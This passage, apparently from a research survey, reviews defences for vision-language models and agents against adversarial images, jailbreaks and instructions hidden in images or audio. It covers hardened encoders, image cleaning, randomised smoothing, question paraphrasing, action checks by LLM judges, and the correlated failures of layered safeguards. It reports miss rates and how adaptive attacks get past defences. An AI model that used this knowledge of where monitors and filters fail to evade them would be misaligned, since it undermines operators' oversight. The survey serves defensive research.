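DAFT's lead over FARE is small for a test of 1,000 questions. Both methods help a great deal under attack, but they lower the model's score on ordinary questions by about 10 points and remove nearly half its ability to answer questions about written text. A company that processes invoices would have to use the weakened model on every document, however rare attacks are.

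Keeping the new embeddings close to CLIP's also limits how robust the encoder can become, according to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026). The researchers trained the rest of LLaVA around encoders that had already been adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and captions. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about pictures averaged 11.7 points higher than with encoders like FARE's. The models also produced less toxic text when given computed jailbreak images with harmful prompts. But adversarially training a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder made it perform worse on both clean and altered images. An operator therefore can't add this protection late without replacing the encoder, and training such an encoder takes far more computation than adapting an existing one.

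None of this training teaches a model to ignore readable words. The noise-hardened CLIP encoders in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* did worse than ordinary CLIP on mislabelled objects. *SCAM* (2025), a study of misleading text in photographs, built a LLaVA around an encoder that resisted such text better on its own, but the full model did not benefit. The study tried only two encoders and one small language model, and it cites another study in which an adversarially trained encoder helped against some attacks of this kind, so the question is still open.

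### Cleaning the image

An operator who can't change the model can process every image before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the attacker's computed noise. A diffusion model alters the image more, adding random noise and then removing noise step by step to redraw the picture as something closer to an ordinary photograph. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares its own purification method with several others, including CLIPure, which cleans the embedding instead of the pixels.

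*CoDefend* (2025) trains its denoiser on pairs of attacked and clean images. This should make it better at removing the kinds of noise in those pairs, but it also brings back a detector's main weakness, because a new attack may add noise unlike any seen in training.

In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested simple image cleaning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. After an attack with ε = 2/255 cut the model's accuracy on general questions to 45%, JPEG compression raised it to 68% and random changes to the image raised it to 70%. Malik and colleagues likewise found that strong random changes raised an ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders. Their attacker knew the model's weights but not that the operator would alter the image.

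JPEG compression did almost nothing against the VISTA images, which had a perturbation budget eight times as large and imitated a different photograph. How well cleaning works therefore depends heavily on the attack. JPEG compression adds almost no delay, while a diffusion model has to run many times for each picture and may redraw small print or a faint lesion incorrectly. A cleaner that works well also preserves planted text, because the text is part of the visible picture.

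### Averaging over noisy copies

A system can answer many altered copies of an input and return the most common answer. JailGuard treats disagreement between copies as an alarm, but here the majority answer is simply the output. If the alteration is random Gaussian noise on every pixel value (randomised smoothing), it is possible to prove how large a change the majority will withstand. For a classifier, the standard guarantee is

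R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change smaller than R can alter the majority answer, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty, since the system has to estimate p from a sample. It also says only that the answer stays the same. A wrong answer to the clean picture stays wrong.

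R is easy to misread because it measures the straight-line distance between two whole pictures, while ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99. Then R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each of them by ε moves the picture by ε · √150,528, or about 388ε. The certificate covers such a change only up to ε = 0.0015, which is less than half of one step on the 255-step pixel scale. To cover two steps at the same p, σ would have to be about 1.3, more than the whole range of a pixel value, and the noise would hide the picture. Turning a single black pixel white moves the picture by √3 ≈ 1.73, so planted words, which change many pixels, fall far outside the guarantee.

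Smoothing is also harder to apply to VLMs because two noisy copies of an input rarely produce the same sentence, so there is no obvious majority to count. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to compare the answers, and its guarantee holds only if that classifier's error rate is bounded. Smoothing also requires many answers to each request. The paper derives formulas by which 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough with little loss, which would make certification practical for current VLMs.

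### Varying the question

PDA (Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation) applies the voting idea to the user's question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15, the language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results decides the final answer. The language model never receives the image, so altered pixels can't affect the questions it writes.

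Against attacks at ε = 2/255, PDA raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 44.5% to 75.4%, compared with 70.3% for the same model with FARE's encoder. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 86.2% to 87.1%, so PDA avoided the usual loss. In a speed test on the larger LLaVA, PDA increased the time per input from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A lighter version without the splitting step took 5.5 seconds.

The attack in this test looks weak. Without a defence, accuracy fell only from 45% to 39% when Xu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255. In the DAFT study, the same undefended model scored 7.7% at 2/255 and 1.5% at 4/255. The two studies used different question samples and probably different scoring, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

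Xu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which optimised the image to work on average across many rewordings of the question, many ways of splitting it, or both. PDA's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%. The attack that accounted for both modelled the defence most completely but reduced accuracy the least. This suggests that it was not optimised well, and that a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

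PDA is based on randomised smoothing but has no certificate, because the proof requires noise on the same input that the attacker changes, and PDA varies the text while the attacker changes the picture. Xu and colleagues did not test it against jailbreaks or planted instructions. If an image's embedding matches that of a different photograph, all 15 questions may get consistent answers about the wrong scene. The VISTA attack's success also hardly depended on how the user worded the request.

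### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

An agent that reads untrusted images or audio can do damage only through the actions it is able to take. An operator might let an agent read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments, but not send money or files. A hidden instruction to transfer money then fails whether it arrived as faint text, adversarial noise or a background voice, and whether or not a detector flagged it.

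This makes the agent less useful. If it can't send email, for example, a person has to send the replies. When the agent needs a risky power, the system can check each action before carrying it out or ask the user to confirm it.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested such checks on 1,119 written descriptions of agent actions, 560 of which a system should block. Yang assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Each check reads only the proposed action, so it doesn't matter how an image led the agent to propose it. One check consisted of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions overall, but 52.9% of those in a collection on cloud systems and related work, which the patterns had not been written for.

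Stricter checks interrupt more legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions but raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised false alarms on 4.

How much human review helps depends on how often the reviewer stops dangerous actions. A judge based on GPT-5.5 referred 47 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. The judge's miss rate would be 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all of them and 9.8% if the reviewer approved all of them. Yang has no data on real reviewers. A user who has to approve dozens of routine actions a day may well stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask for confirmation only when an action is hard to reverse.

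Restricting actions does not prevent a jailbreak, where the harm is in the answer itself, or stop a model from wrongly reporting a scan as healthy. It also fails when the harmful action is of a kind the agent needs to take for its job. The shopping agent in Qian and Kang's study was supposed to click on a product, but it clicked on the wrong one. Some of the defences in AdaptiveVPI also checked each action, but attacks on the defences as a group still usually succeeded.

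### Whether layers fail together

None of these defences stops every attack, so operators often combine several. In Xu and colleagues' test, accuracy under attack was 70% with random changes to the image, 75% with PDA, and 80% with both.

The usual argument for layers multiplies their miss rates, which is correct only if they fail independently. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

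p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two of Yang's language model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Independent failures would have left 1.1% that both missed, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same one. The text patterns and one of these judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

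This supports combining different kinds of check, although Yang's statistical tests did not establish that the patterns and judges fail independently. Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combined system. By one count, adding patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but the combined system missed as many actions as before because any three of the judges together had already caught all the actions the new patterns caught. Actions that were hard for all the judges accounted for an estimated 32% to 62% of their shared failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The study did not include deliberate attempts to evade the checks.

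Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attackers who adapted. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open language model with weak safety training, with up to seven layers and attacked it with text jailbreaks. They first attacked each layer separately and predicted each combination's attack success rate by counting the harmful requests that got past all of its layers. Then they attacked the assembled system.

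| Layers | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters for unusual text | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes of the model's hidden states | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six layers, without a guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |

*From Alotaibi and Ahmed. Without any defence, the ASR was 74%.*

Neither pair did better than its stronger member. The six layers together helped, but less than half as much as expected from testing them separately. In the full system, the guard model did nearly all the blocking. Four of the other layers added little, each blocking at most 30 of 800 attack prompts.

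Some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average correlation between layers other than the guard fell by 71%. Their data do not show that the layers share a particular technical weakness.

The seven layers also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, compared with 26 for the guard alone and 8 for the unprotected model. No single layer had refused 23 of those 83, but some layers alter the prompt or the instructions, and the combination caused new refusals. The guard was also less effective against a second attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. This attack got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

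Both studies used text only. Image defences could share another weakness, because one altered picture could mislead both a guard and the model it protects if they use the same vision encoder. The attacks on guard models are consistent with this, since computed images misled related models but rarely worked on guards with different encoders. A check on the agent's proposed action avoids this weakness because it doesn't read the image.
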